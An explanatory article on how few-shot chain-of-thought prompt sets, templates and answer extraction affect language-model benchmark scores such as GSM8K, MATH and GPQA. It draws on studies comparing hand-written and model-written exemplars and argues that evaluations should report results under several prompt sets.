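# How the choice of few-shot chain-of-thought prompts changes benchmark scores, and why evaluations should report several prompt sets

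## Few-shot chain-of-thought prompts and how they enter a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed list of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. A language model continues a piece of text, so someone has to choose what text to put before each question. In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, that text includes several solved problems with the working written out, and the model then tends to work through the new problem in the same way before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Google's model PaLM 540B correctly answered 56.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt included eight solved problems with their working, compared with 17.9% when the prompt gave only the answers to the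 example problems.

Choosing other problems, writing other solutions to the same eight, or changing the layout would have given PaLM a different prompt and possibly a different score. The size of that difference matters to anyone who compares models by their published scores, because a large enough difference could change which of two models looks better.

### One solved problem, taken apart

Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with a word problem. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each; how many does he have now? In the solution, Roger starts with 5 balls, the cans hold 6, and 5 plus 6 is 11. The last sentence is "The answer is 11."

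The question and solution together form an exemplar. The solution contains a rationale (the written reasoning that leads from question to answer) and the answer, which here sits inside a stock phrase. That phrase shows the model how to finish, and the scoring software may later depend on it. The template is the surrounding text that stays the same from problem to problem. It includes the "Q:" before each question, the "A:" before each solution, the separators between exemplars, any instructions, and the requested form of the answer.

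The tennis balls appear only in the paper's illustration. For the experiments, the team wrote eight exemplars about trees, parked cars, chocolates, lollipops, toys, computers, golf balls and bagels, and used them on every arithmetic benchmark except a multiple-choice one. A prompt set is the full selection of exemplars used for a whole benchmark, including their rationales and order. Later evaluators copy some prompt sets from an early paper or an evaluation library. When most published scores on a benchmark use the same set, it becomes the benchmark-standard prompt.

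A zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt drops the exemplars altogether and just asks for step-by-step reasoning.

### From prompt to score

The test question in the same illustration concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A program builds the prompt by joining the exemplars, then "Q:" and the cafeteria question, then "A:" followed by a blank. The model writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding, which Wei and colleagues used, always picks the most likely token. Other rules draw at random, so the same model can give different replies to the same prompt.

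In the illustration, the reply subtracts 20 from 23, adds 6 to the remaining 3, and ends with "The answer is 9." Answer extraction is the rule, or sometimes a second model, that reads the final answer out of the reply. A simple rule takes the number after "The answer is" and awards one point if it matches the answer key. When the tennis-ball exemplar has no rationale, the illustrated reply is just 27, which gets no point. The chain-of-thought gain is the model's accuracy over a whole benchmark with step-by-step reasoning minus its accuracy when it answers directly. For PaLM, the gain was 39 percentage points.

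A reply can also contain the right number and still be marked wrong if its ending isn't worded the way the extraction rule expects. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that the evaluators chose one variant of a school mathematics task for its better parsing rules, then applied both a strict and a flexible extraction rule.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, write the procedure as three operations: wrap the question in a prompt, draw a reply from the model, extract an answer. If the prompt set and the template get symbols of their own, accuracy becomes

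accuracy(M, S, T, D, X, E) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[E(yᵢ) = aᵢ]

Here M is the model, S the prompt set, T the template, D the decoding rule, E the extraction rule, and X the list of n test items, each a question qᵢ with its correct answer aᵢ. M produces the reply yᵢ under D when given qᵢ combined with S and T. The bracket equals 1 if the extracted answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Of these six inputs, a leaderboard usually prints only the model beside the score. The rest may be in the notes or not reported at all. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for a science benchmark, is better than most because it includes a zero-shot prompt, a prompt with five exemplars, and the extraction pattern. (The sample question shown under both prompts even lists its answer options in a different order in each.) But each model gets a single accuracy figure, with no label saying which prompt produced it.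 GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.20% works out at 188.5 questions out of 198. A single run can't score half a question, so the figure is probably an average over the two prompts.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on prompt sets comes from a few tests of mathematics and science.

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems written by people. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced it, reports that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious errors and says that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Evaluators score models on its 1,319 test problems. PaLM's score of 56.9% was a record in 2022. Evaluators still use GSM8K to test smaller open models such as EngGPT2, but it was not on the long list of benchmarks that the testing firm Artificial Analysis kept in late 2026.

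MATH is harder. It has 12,500 problems from American mathematics competitions, divided into five levels of difficulty, and 5,000 of them are for testing, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* is 99.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-5. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), which uses 500 problems that the company sampled from MATH, had a top score of 96.4% in January 2026. Vals AI has since stopped running it on new models because scores have clustered near the top.

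GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search does not reveal the answers. LLM Stats counts 448 questions. The Diamond subset keeps 198 that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts did. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. GPT-6 Astra led the list in October 2026 with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers.

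MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, each with ten answer options, in 14 subjects. In November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, at 89.8%. That model was already a year old, so newer ones may well do better.

The top models on these lists are mostly reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, without exemplars to show them how. Their scores leave little room for improvement. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks are highly saturated. Models with indistinguishable scores can still differ in ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a judge model compared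 pairs of correct solutions to easy questions, and its verdicts predicted performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

### Sampling error

Even with all six inputs fixed and published, a score carries some luck, because the test has only so many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The quantity of interest is the accuracy a model would have on the whole pool, and the score on the test estimates it. The typical size of the miss is the standard error. For questions marked right or wrong it is

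standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 80% accuracy on GSM8K this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/1,319), or about 1.1 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions it gives about 2.8. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so an 80% on GPQA Diamond means something between 74% and 86%.

| Benchmark | Test items | Standard error at 80% (points) | Best score above | Standard error at that score (points) |
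|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.1 | – | – |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.6 | – | – |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 | 99.4% | 0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.8 | 96.3% | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 0.4 | 89.8% | 0.3 |

The error shrinks near the top, but so do the gaps between models. The first ten models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list span 2.3 points, or four and a half questions.

When two models are compared, both scores have sampling error. If both score around 80% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, and the gap has to reach nearly 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends a more sensitive test that uses the difference between the two models on each question, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their question-by-question scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.8 points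 and a gap of 5.6 is enough. Few leaderboards run either test. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

Sampling error is large enough to explain some disagreements between evaluators. For example, Epoch AI lists a GPQA Diamond score of 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro from its developer and 84.8% from its own independent run, a gap smaller than the standard error of 2.6. But GPT-5's scores on MATH problems, 99.4% from Artificial Analysis and 96.0% from Vals AI, differ by more than three times the standard error of the gap. The two firms used different set-ups. Vals AI drew its own sample of problems and put one short worked example in the prompt, and Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5 at its "High" setting. Any of these choices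 or the extraction rule could be responsible, and we can't tell which from the two published scores.

Miller splits the error in a score into two parts, one from the choice of test questions and one from randomness in the model's replies. Asking each question several times reduces only the second. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

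Neither part includes the choice of exemplars. Testing another thousand questions with the same eight exemplars would give a more precise estimate of the score with those exemplars, but it wouldn't show what the score would be with eight different ones. Finding that out requires changing the prompt set and running the benchmark again, as Wei and colleagues did on a small scale.

### Prompt spread and rank correlation

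Suppose an evaluator runs four models on one benchmark with four prompt sets and gets these invented accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 79 | 80 | 83 | 81 | 1.8 |
| B | 80 | 81 | 78 | 81 | 80 | 1.4 |
| C | 77 | 76 | 74 | 77 | 76 | 1.4 |
| D | 70 | 72 | 73 | 69 | 71 | 1.8 |

The standard deviation measures how far a model's scores typically lie from their mean. For model A, the differences from the mean are 1, −2, −1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of scores) and taking the square root gives a prompt spread of 1.8 percentage points. Prompt spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt sets or templates. The range, highest minus lowest, is 4 points. It tends to grow as an evaluator tries more prompts, so ranges from different experiments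 are hard to compare. A's ceiling score, the best accuracy found for it by changing only the prompt, is 83.

Rank correlation compares the order of the models, not their accuracies. The order is A, B, C, D under set 1 and B, A, C, D under set 2. Spearman's version takes the difference d between each model's two ranks and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is now the number of models. A and B each move by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the result is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. Kendall's version subtracts the number of model pairs that change order from the number that keep it, then divides by the total number of pairs. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one flips, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

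The rank correlation is 0.8 even though the winner has changed, and a swap between C and D at the bottom would have given the same value. Rank correlation also does not reflect shifts that leave the order unchanged, so a high value can hide large changes, as it does with Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, which adjusts for the size of each test. When they replaced their usual adjustment with the full test size, the old and new orderings of the 60 benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

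## Worked solutions written by people

The paper that introduced few-shot chain-of-thought prompting also tests how much the prompt set matters. Wei and colleagues had one co-author, Annotator A, write the rationales for the paper's eight exemplars. Two other co-authors, B and C, independently wrote rationales for the same questions, with the sole instruction to write out the steps that lead to the answer. A also wrote a second, more concise version. The team then drew three sets of eight exemplars at random from GSM8K's training problems, which come with solutions by crowd workers.

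The team ran these tests on LaMDA 137B, a weaker Google model than PaLM, because queries to PaLM and GPT-3 were limited and expensive. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are other collections of word problems, most of which take fewer steps to solve than those in GSM8K. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five random orders of the exemplars. The last row gives the prompt spread over the seven sets with rationales.

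| Prompt set | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Annotator A | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Annotator B | 15.5 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 58.2 |
| Annotator C | 17.6 | 37.5 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Annotator A, concise | 11.1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K training set, draw 1 | 12.6 | 32.8 | 44.1 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K training set, draw 2 | 12.7 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 60.9 |
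| GSM8K training set, draw 3 | 12.6 | 35.6 | 44.4 | 54.2 |
| Prompt spread (points) | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

All seven sets with rationales beat the prompt without them on all four benchmarks, but the size of the gain varies a lot. On GSM8K, it ranges from 4.6 points with the concise rationales to 11.1 with C's. Correcting LaMDA's arithmetic with a calculator raised A's score from 14.3% to 17.8%. Replacing A's rationales with C's raised it about as much, although the questions and answers in the two prompts are identical.

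The texts look fairly similar. In one exemplar, workers plant trees until a grove of 15 has 21. Before giving the answer, A uses three short sentences, B uses one, and C uses four, including one explaining that the difference between the two counts must be the number planted. When Shawn gets two toys from each parent, A adds four toys at once, whereas C adds two from his mother and then two from his father. B's rationales often use fewer sentences than A's but scored slightly higher, which doesn't quite fit the idea that a weak model does better when it copies smaller steps. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, though, so the 1.2-point difference between A and B could easily be due to chance, while the 6.5-point difference between C's set and the concise one almost certainly isn't.

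### The concise rationales

The concise set ranked last of the seven on GSM8K and first on SVAMP. C's set scored highest on GSM8K and ASDiv, and the second random draw scored highest on MAWPS. The best prompt set therefore depended on the benchmark. The rank correlation between the GSM8K and SVAMP orderings of the seven sets is 0.02, but it rises to 0.64 if the concise set is excluded.

The concise set's first place on SVAMP is shaky. SVAMP has 1,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the lead over C's set is only 1.2. The change between benchmarks is harder to put down to luck. The concise set trailed C's by 6.5 points on GSM8K and led it by 1.2 on SVAMP, a swing of 7.7 points with a standard error of roughly 2.6. (That is probably too cautious, since it treats the two prompts as if they had faced different questions.)

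One exemplar may help explain why brevity hurt on one benchmark and not on the other. In it, a server room has nine computers, and someone installs five more on each of four days. A's original rationale states the starting number, the days and the daily additions before doing the two calculations. The concise version goes straight to 5 × 4 = 20 and 9 + 20 = 29.

An even terser prompt in the same study had the model write only an equation before its answer. It scored 5.4% on GSM8K, lower than with no rationale, but 35.1% on SVAMP, close to the score with A's full rationales. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K's questions are too hard for the model to translate directly into an equation. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points,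 and answered 6. The equation equals 9, the right answer, so LaMDA also made an arithmetic mistake. Without it, the mistake in the equation would have gone unnoticed. With full rationales, LaMDA worked out 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second half and got 9.

The concise rationales fall between the bare equation and the full sentences, so the same explanation may apply, namely that the extra sentences add little on short problems but are needed on longer ones. This is a guess, because the team didn't test concise rationales on short and long problems separately.

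A had modelled the concise version on the solutions that come with GSM8K, and the three random draws contain actual GSM8K solutions. These four sets scored lowest on GSM8K, so imitating the benchmark's own style evidently gave no advantage there. The draws weren't fully random, though, because the team accepted only problems of at most 60 tokens that took at most two steps to solve, to fit the model's input limit and match A's exemplars. The draws therefore contained none of GSM8K's longer solutions.

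Even with the source fixed, the choice of exemplars changed scores on MAWPS by up to 7 points. The three draws scored 53.9%, 60.9% and 54.2% there, but 12.6%, 12.7% and 12.6% on GSM8K. An evaluator who had tried them only on GSM8K would have missed the effect.

### Exemplar order and the coin-flip task

Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering exemplars changed GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment-classification task from 54.3% to 93.4%. Reordering had a small effect on LaMDA when the exemplars included rationales and the tasks were arithmetic. Across the five orders, the standard deviation on GSM8K was at most 1.0 point for any of the seven sets. The largest standard deviation on any of the four arithmetic benchmarks was 4.7 points, for the third random draw on MAWPS.

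Because LaMDA's scores varied so little, the team ran every other model with a single order to save computing time. PaLM's record 56.9% on GSM8K comes from one run with one order of one author's exemplars. The LaMDA experiments suggest that another order wouldn't have changed PaLM's score much, but they don't show how much C's rationales would have changed it.

Scores varied much more with the choice of rationales on a task outside arithmetic. The model has to say whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. LaMDA scored 49.0% without rationales, about the same as guessing. It scored 99.6% with A's rationales, 77.5% with B's and 71.4% with C's. Changing the order of the examples also affected the scores, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points for B's rationales and 11.1 for C's, but only 0.3 for A's.

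The paper's explanation is that several exemplars in a row with the same answer push the model towards that answer. The paper's printed order does have four "no" exemplars in a row. But shuffling hardly affected the score with A's rationales, so runs of the same answer can't fully explain the effect. A's rationales count the flips, state whether the count is odd or even, and then conclude. A model that follows this procedure probably relies less on earlier answers. If that's right, sensitivity to order depends partly on how well the rationales are written, and testing order with one good prompt set will underestimate the sensitivity of others.

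C's rationales were the best on GSM8K, but they were the worst of the three annotators' on the coin task, on joining the last letters of names, on working out dates (by very little) and on planning a robot's actions. Of these comparisons, only the robot test used PaLM, and its scores were 91.7%, 88.3% and 85.0% for A, B and C. With 120 examples, those gaps aren't much larger than the sampling error.

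In a preliminary experiment, two co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items. A third then wrote one with which the model did the task perfectly.

### How far the results support a claim of robustness

Wei and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting for arithmetic is robust to different annotators, exemplars and exemplar orders, and to the number of exemplars, which they varied on five datasets. The table supports this if "robust" means that prompting with rationales beats prompting without them. Every set did so on every benchmark in the table, by at least 3.3 points.

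There are exceptions outside that table. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems with its own four exemplars, LaMDA's accuracy fell from 25.5% to 20.6% when the prompt included rationales. AQuA has only 254 questions, so chance could explain that drop. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of commonsense questions, and rationales lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper lists the imperfect transfer between models as a limitation.

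The score itself is not robust to the choice of prompts. C's rationales produced a GSM8K score more than 50% higher than the concise ones did. Even a comparison between methods can change with the prompt set. A's full-sentence rationales scored higher than the bare equation on SVAMP and ASDiv, but on each benchmark, the rationales from two of the three random draws scored lower than it. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that prompt engineering "still does matter" and gives the coin task as an example. Its main claim is that the method works, which requires only that the gain stay positive, but a leaderboard also depends on the score itself.

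### How one author's exemplars became the standard

Researchers trying to beat a published record have a reason to copy the prompt that produced it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reused A's eight exemplars to test Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text. The largest Minerva model scored 58.8% on GSM8K, against a published 56.5% for PaLM. Different prompts could easily have produced a gap of that size, so it made sense to use the same one.

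For MATH, the Minerva team made its own prompt. It picked eight problems at random, threw out those whose text contained commands for drawing figures, and kept four so that the prompt and most test questions would fit into 1,024 tokens. That limit allowed comparisons with a wide range of models. The team cut longer inputs from the left, so an unusually long question would have removed the beginning of the first exemplar.

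The four surviving problems involve finding the domain of an expression with a square root, the determinant of a product of two matrices, the number of times Terrell must lift a lighter pair of weights, and a ratio from a pair of linear equations. None is about geometry, probability or number theory, all of which MATH covers. The ban on drawing commands may have made geometry problems in particular less likely to be chosen. The rationales are the solutions supplied with MATH, and the team ended each with an added line that gives the final answer, followed by "I hope it is correct." The scoring program searches for that line.

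Neither prompt was chosen by comparing scores. Wei and colleagues state that their exemplars did not undergo prompt engineering, and the Minerva team chose its four at random and by length. The published record came from A's rationales, although in the only comparison that included them, they came third of seven on GSM8K, 3.3 points behind C's.

Evaluation libraries then made the choice nearly automatic. The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program that runs many benchmarks, has a task called gsm8k_cot with the eight exemplars built in. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025), a paper about saving memory, uses this task and reprints the prompt, which still contains A's sentences about the trees, the cars and Leah's chocolates word for word. Papers like this use the benchmark only to check that compression hasn't made a model worse, so the people working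 on them have little reason to reconsider the exemplars.

Some papers now name the MATH benchmark after the Minerva prompt. *TempoBench* (2025) lists "MINERVA Math" among its standard tests and credits it to Lewkowycz and colleagues, who wrote none of the problems. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, also lists Minerva MATH, with four exemplars. It uses eight for GSM8K and marks both sets as human-written. It also uses eight for GSM Symbolic, a GSM8K variant. Decoding is no longer greedy, as *Olmo 3* samples eight replies to each GSM8K question.

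*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) uses the same counts, eight and four, for two groups of models that it tests with different libraries. It runs Llama models in the LM Evaluation Harness, and OLMo and Tülu models in a library built around *OLMES* (2024). *OLMES* proposes an evaluation standard and includes a written procedure for choosing five exemplars by hand, in which the evaluator goes through the training set from the beginning in batches of ten. Such a procedure at least lets others see where the exemplars came from, which they can't learn from a count in a table.

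### Where recent evaluations depart from it

Evaluation tables usually give the number of exemplars as "8-shot" or "4-shot", but prompts with the same number of exemplars can differ. *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (2025) reports 8-shot results on GSM8K, but its eight exemplars are a random sample from the training set, and the template adds "Let's think step by step." A reader who saw only "GSM8K, 8-shot" couldn't tell this prompt from A's.

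Other evaluations also change the number of exemplars. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) keeps four for MATH but uses five for GSM8K. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses four for GSM8K in its main tests and none in its experiments with extra test-time computation. It also had to widen its answer extraction to accept both "The answer is", the ending in A's rationales, and the "####" that precedes the answer in GSM8K's own solutions.

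The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes five exemplars drawn at random from GSM8K's training set. Llama 3.2 gets an extra instruction about how to end its reply, because this improves its performance. This may well be fairer to Llama, whose score might otherwise suffer from a formatting habit, but it also means that the models no longer share a template. The table therefore compares each model's score under the prompt that the evaluators chose for it.

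Libraries disagree in their defaults as well:

- Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, part of the UK government's evaluation library, includes ten exemplars, which it picks by shuffling with a fixed random seed of 42. Changing the seed gives a new prompt set.
- EvalScope's *GSM8K* shows four exemplars with GSM8K's own solutions, starting with Natalia, who sells clips to her friends, and asks for the answer in a box.
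- DeepEval uses three and permits no more, so its users can't run the eight-exemplar prompt through the standard setting.

Anyone who runs all three on the same model with default settings will get GSM8K scores from three different prompt sets, none of them A's.

Models trained to follow instructions often get a version of the prompt laid out as a conversation. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares two chat-style prompts for GSM8K with one adapted from the evaluation of base models, which have not had that training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopts chat variations for its instruction-trained models. So even one developer's GSM8K scores may come from different prompts at different stages of training.

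Exemplars suited to one benchmark might give misleading scores on another. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) compares a small base model with a "soup", made by averaging several sets of trained weights. Without a separate thinking phase, the base model and the soup score 60.7% and 59.3% on MATH-500, but 80.5% and 63.5% on GSM8K. The evaluators used MATH-style exemplars for both benchmarks. They suspect that these suit GSM8K poorly and that the soup is more sensitive to the mismatch. If so, much of the 17-point gap between two versions of one model comes from the prompt.

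This is only a suspicion until someone repeats the test with ordinary GSM8K exemplars. It also seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues, who used A's eight exemplars on four benchmarks and concluded that exemplars needn't come from the dataset under test. But those four benchmarks all consist of simple word problems. Competition mathematics, with its formulas and typesetting commands, is much less like GSM8K than SVAMP is.

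### Exemplars chosen by clinicians

Convenience and chance had so much to do with the standard prompts that experts might choose better exemplars. A panel of clinicians had helped select the best exemplars for each of several medical benchmarks for Google's model Flan-PaLM. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4's results using those exemplars with its results using randomly chosen ones.

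| Benchmark | Random exemplars (%) | Clinicians' exemplars (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 78.63 | 78.24 |
| MedQA, four options | 81.38 | 82.33 |
| MedMCQA | 72.36 | 71.36 |
| PubMedQA | 74.40 | 74.00 |

Random exemplars did slightly better on three of the four, but all the differences are small enough to be luck. On MedQA's 1,273 US questions, for example, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Including exemplars made more difference than which kind was used. GPT-4 scored 74.71% on the five-option questions with no exemplars, about 4 points less than with either kind.

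In the random condition, however, Nori and colleagues drew five new exemplars from the rest of the dataset for each test question, so good and bad draws averaged out over the benchmark. The clinicians' selection therefore did no better than a typical random one. Some random sets could still have scored much lower or higher, which this experiment would not have shown.

The exemplars also had no rationales. The template shows a question and its options and then asks for the letter of the answer, and GPT-4 generated a single token in reply. The comparison therefore tests which questions to use as exemplars, and it can't show whether a clinician's written reasoning would work better than anyone else's. The team tried step-by-step reasoning on a sample of the US medical licensing exam and saw no benefit, but that prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step and contained no worked solutions.

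## Worked solutions written by models

A language model can write rationales for hundreds of training questions, far more than Wei and colleagues' three annotators could reasonably produce. Researchers can then build many prompt sets from these rationales and keep the best one. In 2022 and 2023, several teams reported that prompts made this way matched or beat the standard hand-written exemplars on GSM8K. These results don't establish that models write better exemplars than people do, because the model-written rationales often differed in length too, and some of these prompts were selected from many candidates, unlike the hand-written ones.

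### Generating and filtering rationales

The usual procedure starts with training questions that have known answers. The researcher gives the model one question at a time, either after a few seed exemplars or with an instruction to think step by step. The model writes a rationale and an answer, and a program throws both away if the answer doesn't match the key. The researcher then picks a few of the remaining solutions as exemplars.

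*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) samples 128 rationales for each of 128 training questions and keeps the correct ones, giving priority to the shortest. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark that combines images with text, a model that gets an answer wrong receives the correct one and writes a new rationale, and people check some of the results. Supplying the answer keeps hard questions in the pool, but the new rationale may just justify an answer that the model couldn't work out.

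A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, print exemplars that their method chose, and some contain false steps. In one, a physics class has 70 men and 30 women, and two-sevenths of the men are married. The rationale later gives the number of women as 70, but no other step uses that number, so it still reaches the right answer, that 50 of the 70 men, or 5/7, are single. In an exemplar for GSM8K, Leah earns 28 dollars, spends 4 and saves half the rest. The rationale writes this as 28 − 4 / 2 = 12, although the expression equals 26. Bad reasoning leads to the right answer even more often on multiple-choice questions, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

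The filter also changes the mix of questions. With Annotator A's eight exemplars, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 83% of the GSM8K questions that take two steps but 15% of those that take eight. A pool of its correct solutions will contain mostly questions with few steps unless someone corrects for this.

### Auto-CoT

*Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Auto-CoT, a method for benchmarks without an answer key. A program sorts the test questions into clusters of similar ones, usually eight, and looks for a question near the centre of each cluster. The model writes a rationale for each question after the phrase "Let's think step by step." The program accepts questions of up to 60 tokens and rationales of up to five steps.

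Nobody checks the answers, so some exemplars are wrong, on average 1.7 of the eight for GSM8K. In one of them, Sloane counts 100 customers on the first day and 150 on the second, and the three-day total is 500. The question asks for the third day's count, which is 250, but the rationale gives the total, 500, as the answer.

Even so, Auto-CoT scored 47.9% on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, against 46.9% for A's exemplars. With Codex (code-davinci-002), it scored 62.8% against 59.4%. On MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, A's exemplars did better with Codex, scoring 96.8% against 93.2%.

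Wrong exemplars do more harm when they resemble the test question. Zhang and colleagues retested GPT-3 on the 128 MultiArith questions it had answered wrongly without exemplars. GPT-3 failed on 46.9% of them when the exemplars were the most similar questions available, and on 25.8% when the exemplars were random. In one case, several exemplars confused the time to cook "the rest" of some potatoes with the time to cook all of them, and the model then made the same mistake. When the exemplars came from different clusters, accuracy hardly fell even if half of them were wrong.

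Breaking the link between reasoning and answer lowered accuracy much more. When the team shuffled the rationales among A's exemplars, so that each question was paired with the solution to another, accuracy on MultiArith dropped from 91.7% to 43.8%. Shuffling the answers instead reduced it to 17.0%. These tests corrupted every exemplar, so they aren't directly comparable with the test in which half were wrong. But they suggest that a false step in an otherwise coherent rationale, like the one about the physics class, may not matter much.

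### Automate-CoT

Shum and colleagues' method, Automate-CoT, does use an answer key. It first prompts the model with the hand-written exemplars and collects one rationale for each training question. It then discards rationales with wrong answers until it has a pool of 100 exemplars. Finally, it searches the pool for the best combination, usually of eight.

The search gives each of the eight places in the prompt its own list of probabilities, one for every exemplar in the pool. It draws several prompt sets according to these probabilities and tests each on a batch of training questions. The loss L measures how unlikely the model considers the correct answers, so lower is better. For place i, the program then computes

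gᵢ = (1/(I − 1)) · Σₖ (L(Tₖ) − L̄) · ∇ log P(tᵢₖ)

where I is the number of prompt sets drawn, Tₖ is one of them, L̄ is their average loss, and tᵢₖ is the exemplar that Tₖ has in place i. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the probabilities to make that exemplar more likely. The program moves a small step against gᵢ. If two prompt sets have losses of 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.5, so the exemplars in the first become more likely and those in the second less so. This technique, called a policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning. It needs only the model's output probabilities, which OpenAI's interface supplied, and no access to the model's internal weights.

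The search uses 100 training questions and selects the combination that scores best on another 100 validation questions. The selected combination is then evaluated on the test set, which is not used before that point. Prompt optimisers automate the same kind of search, and evaluators have since tried them on the HELM benchmark suite.

Shum and colleagues report these GSM8K accuracies, in per cent:

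| Model | Hand-written | Auto-CoT | Automate-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 67.6 |

With code-davinci-002, the 4.5-point gain over the hand-written set is about 2.4 standard errors, so it's probably real. The 2.8-point gain with text-davinci-002 could be luck. Both models date from 2022 and are much weaker than current ones.

The table's comparison with Auto-CoT is not entirely fair because the scores come from different sources. Zhang and colleagues reported 62.8% for Auto-CoT and 59.4% for the hand-written exemplars, a 3.4-point advantage for Auto-CoT. The table's baseline of 63.1% for the hand-written exemplars comes from another source and makes Auto-CoT look slightly worse.

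Papers report at least four scores for A's exemplars on GSM8K with code-davinci-002. Besides the 59.4% and the 63.1%, Shum and colleagues got 61.8% in a rerun, and Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, got 61.0% after adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The test questions were the same, so chance in which questions were drawn can't explain the differences. The template or answer extraction might have differed, or the company may have updated the model. The range of 3.7 points is nearly as large as the gain that Automate-CoT reports, although its score of 67.6% is higher than all four.

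### Random draws from the pool

Shum and colleagues also skipped the search and drew exemplars at random from the pool five times. Accuracy varied widely between draws on six benchmarks. The average draw still beat the hand-written set on GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions, but not on others, so someone who generated a single random prompt set could easily get a worse score than with the hand-written one.

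Automate-CoT beat the hand-written set when its pool held 20 or more exemplars, but with only ten it did no better, and sometimes worse. Three searches on GSM8K, each using a different sample of training questions, produced prompt sets that scored 67.3%, 67.6% and 67.9%. The search seems to find sets of similar quality each time, even though sets drawn at random from a pool differ a lot.

### Order

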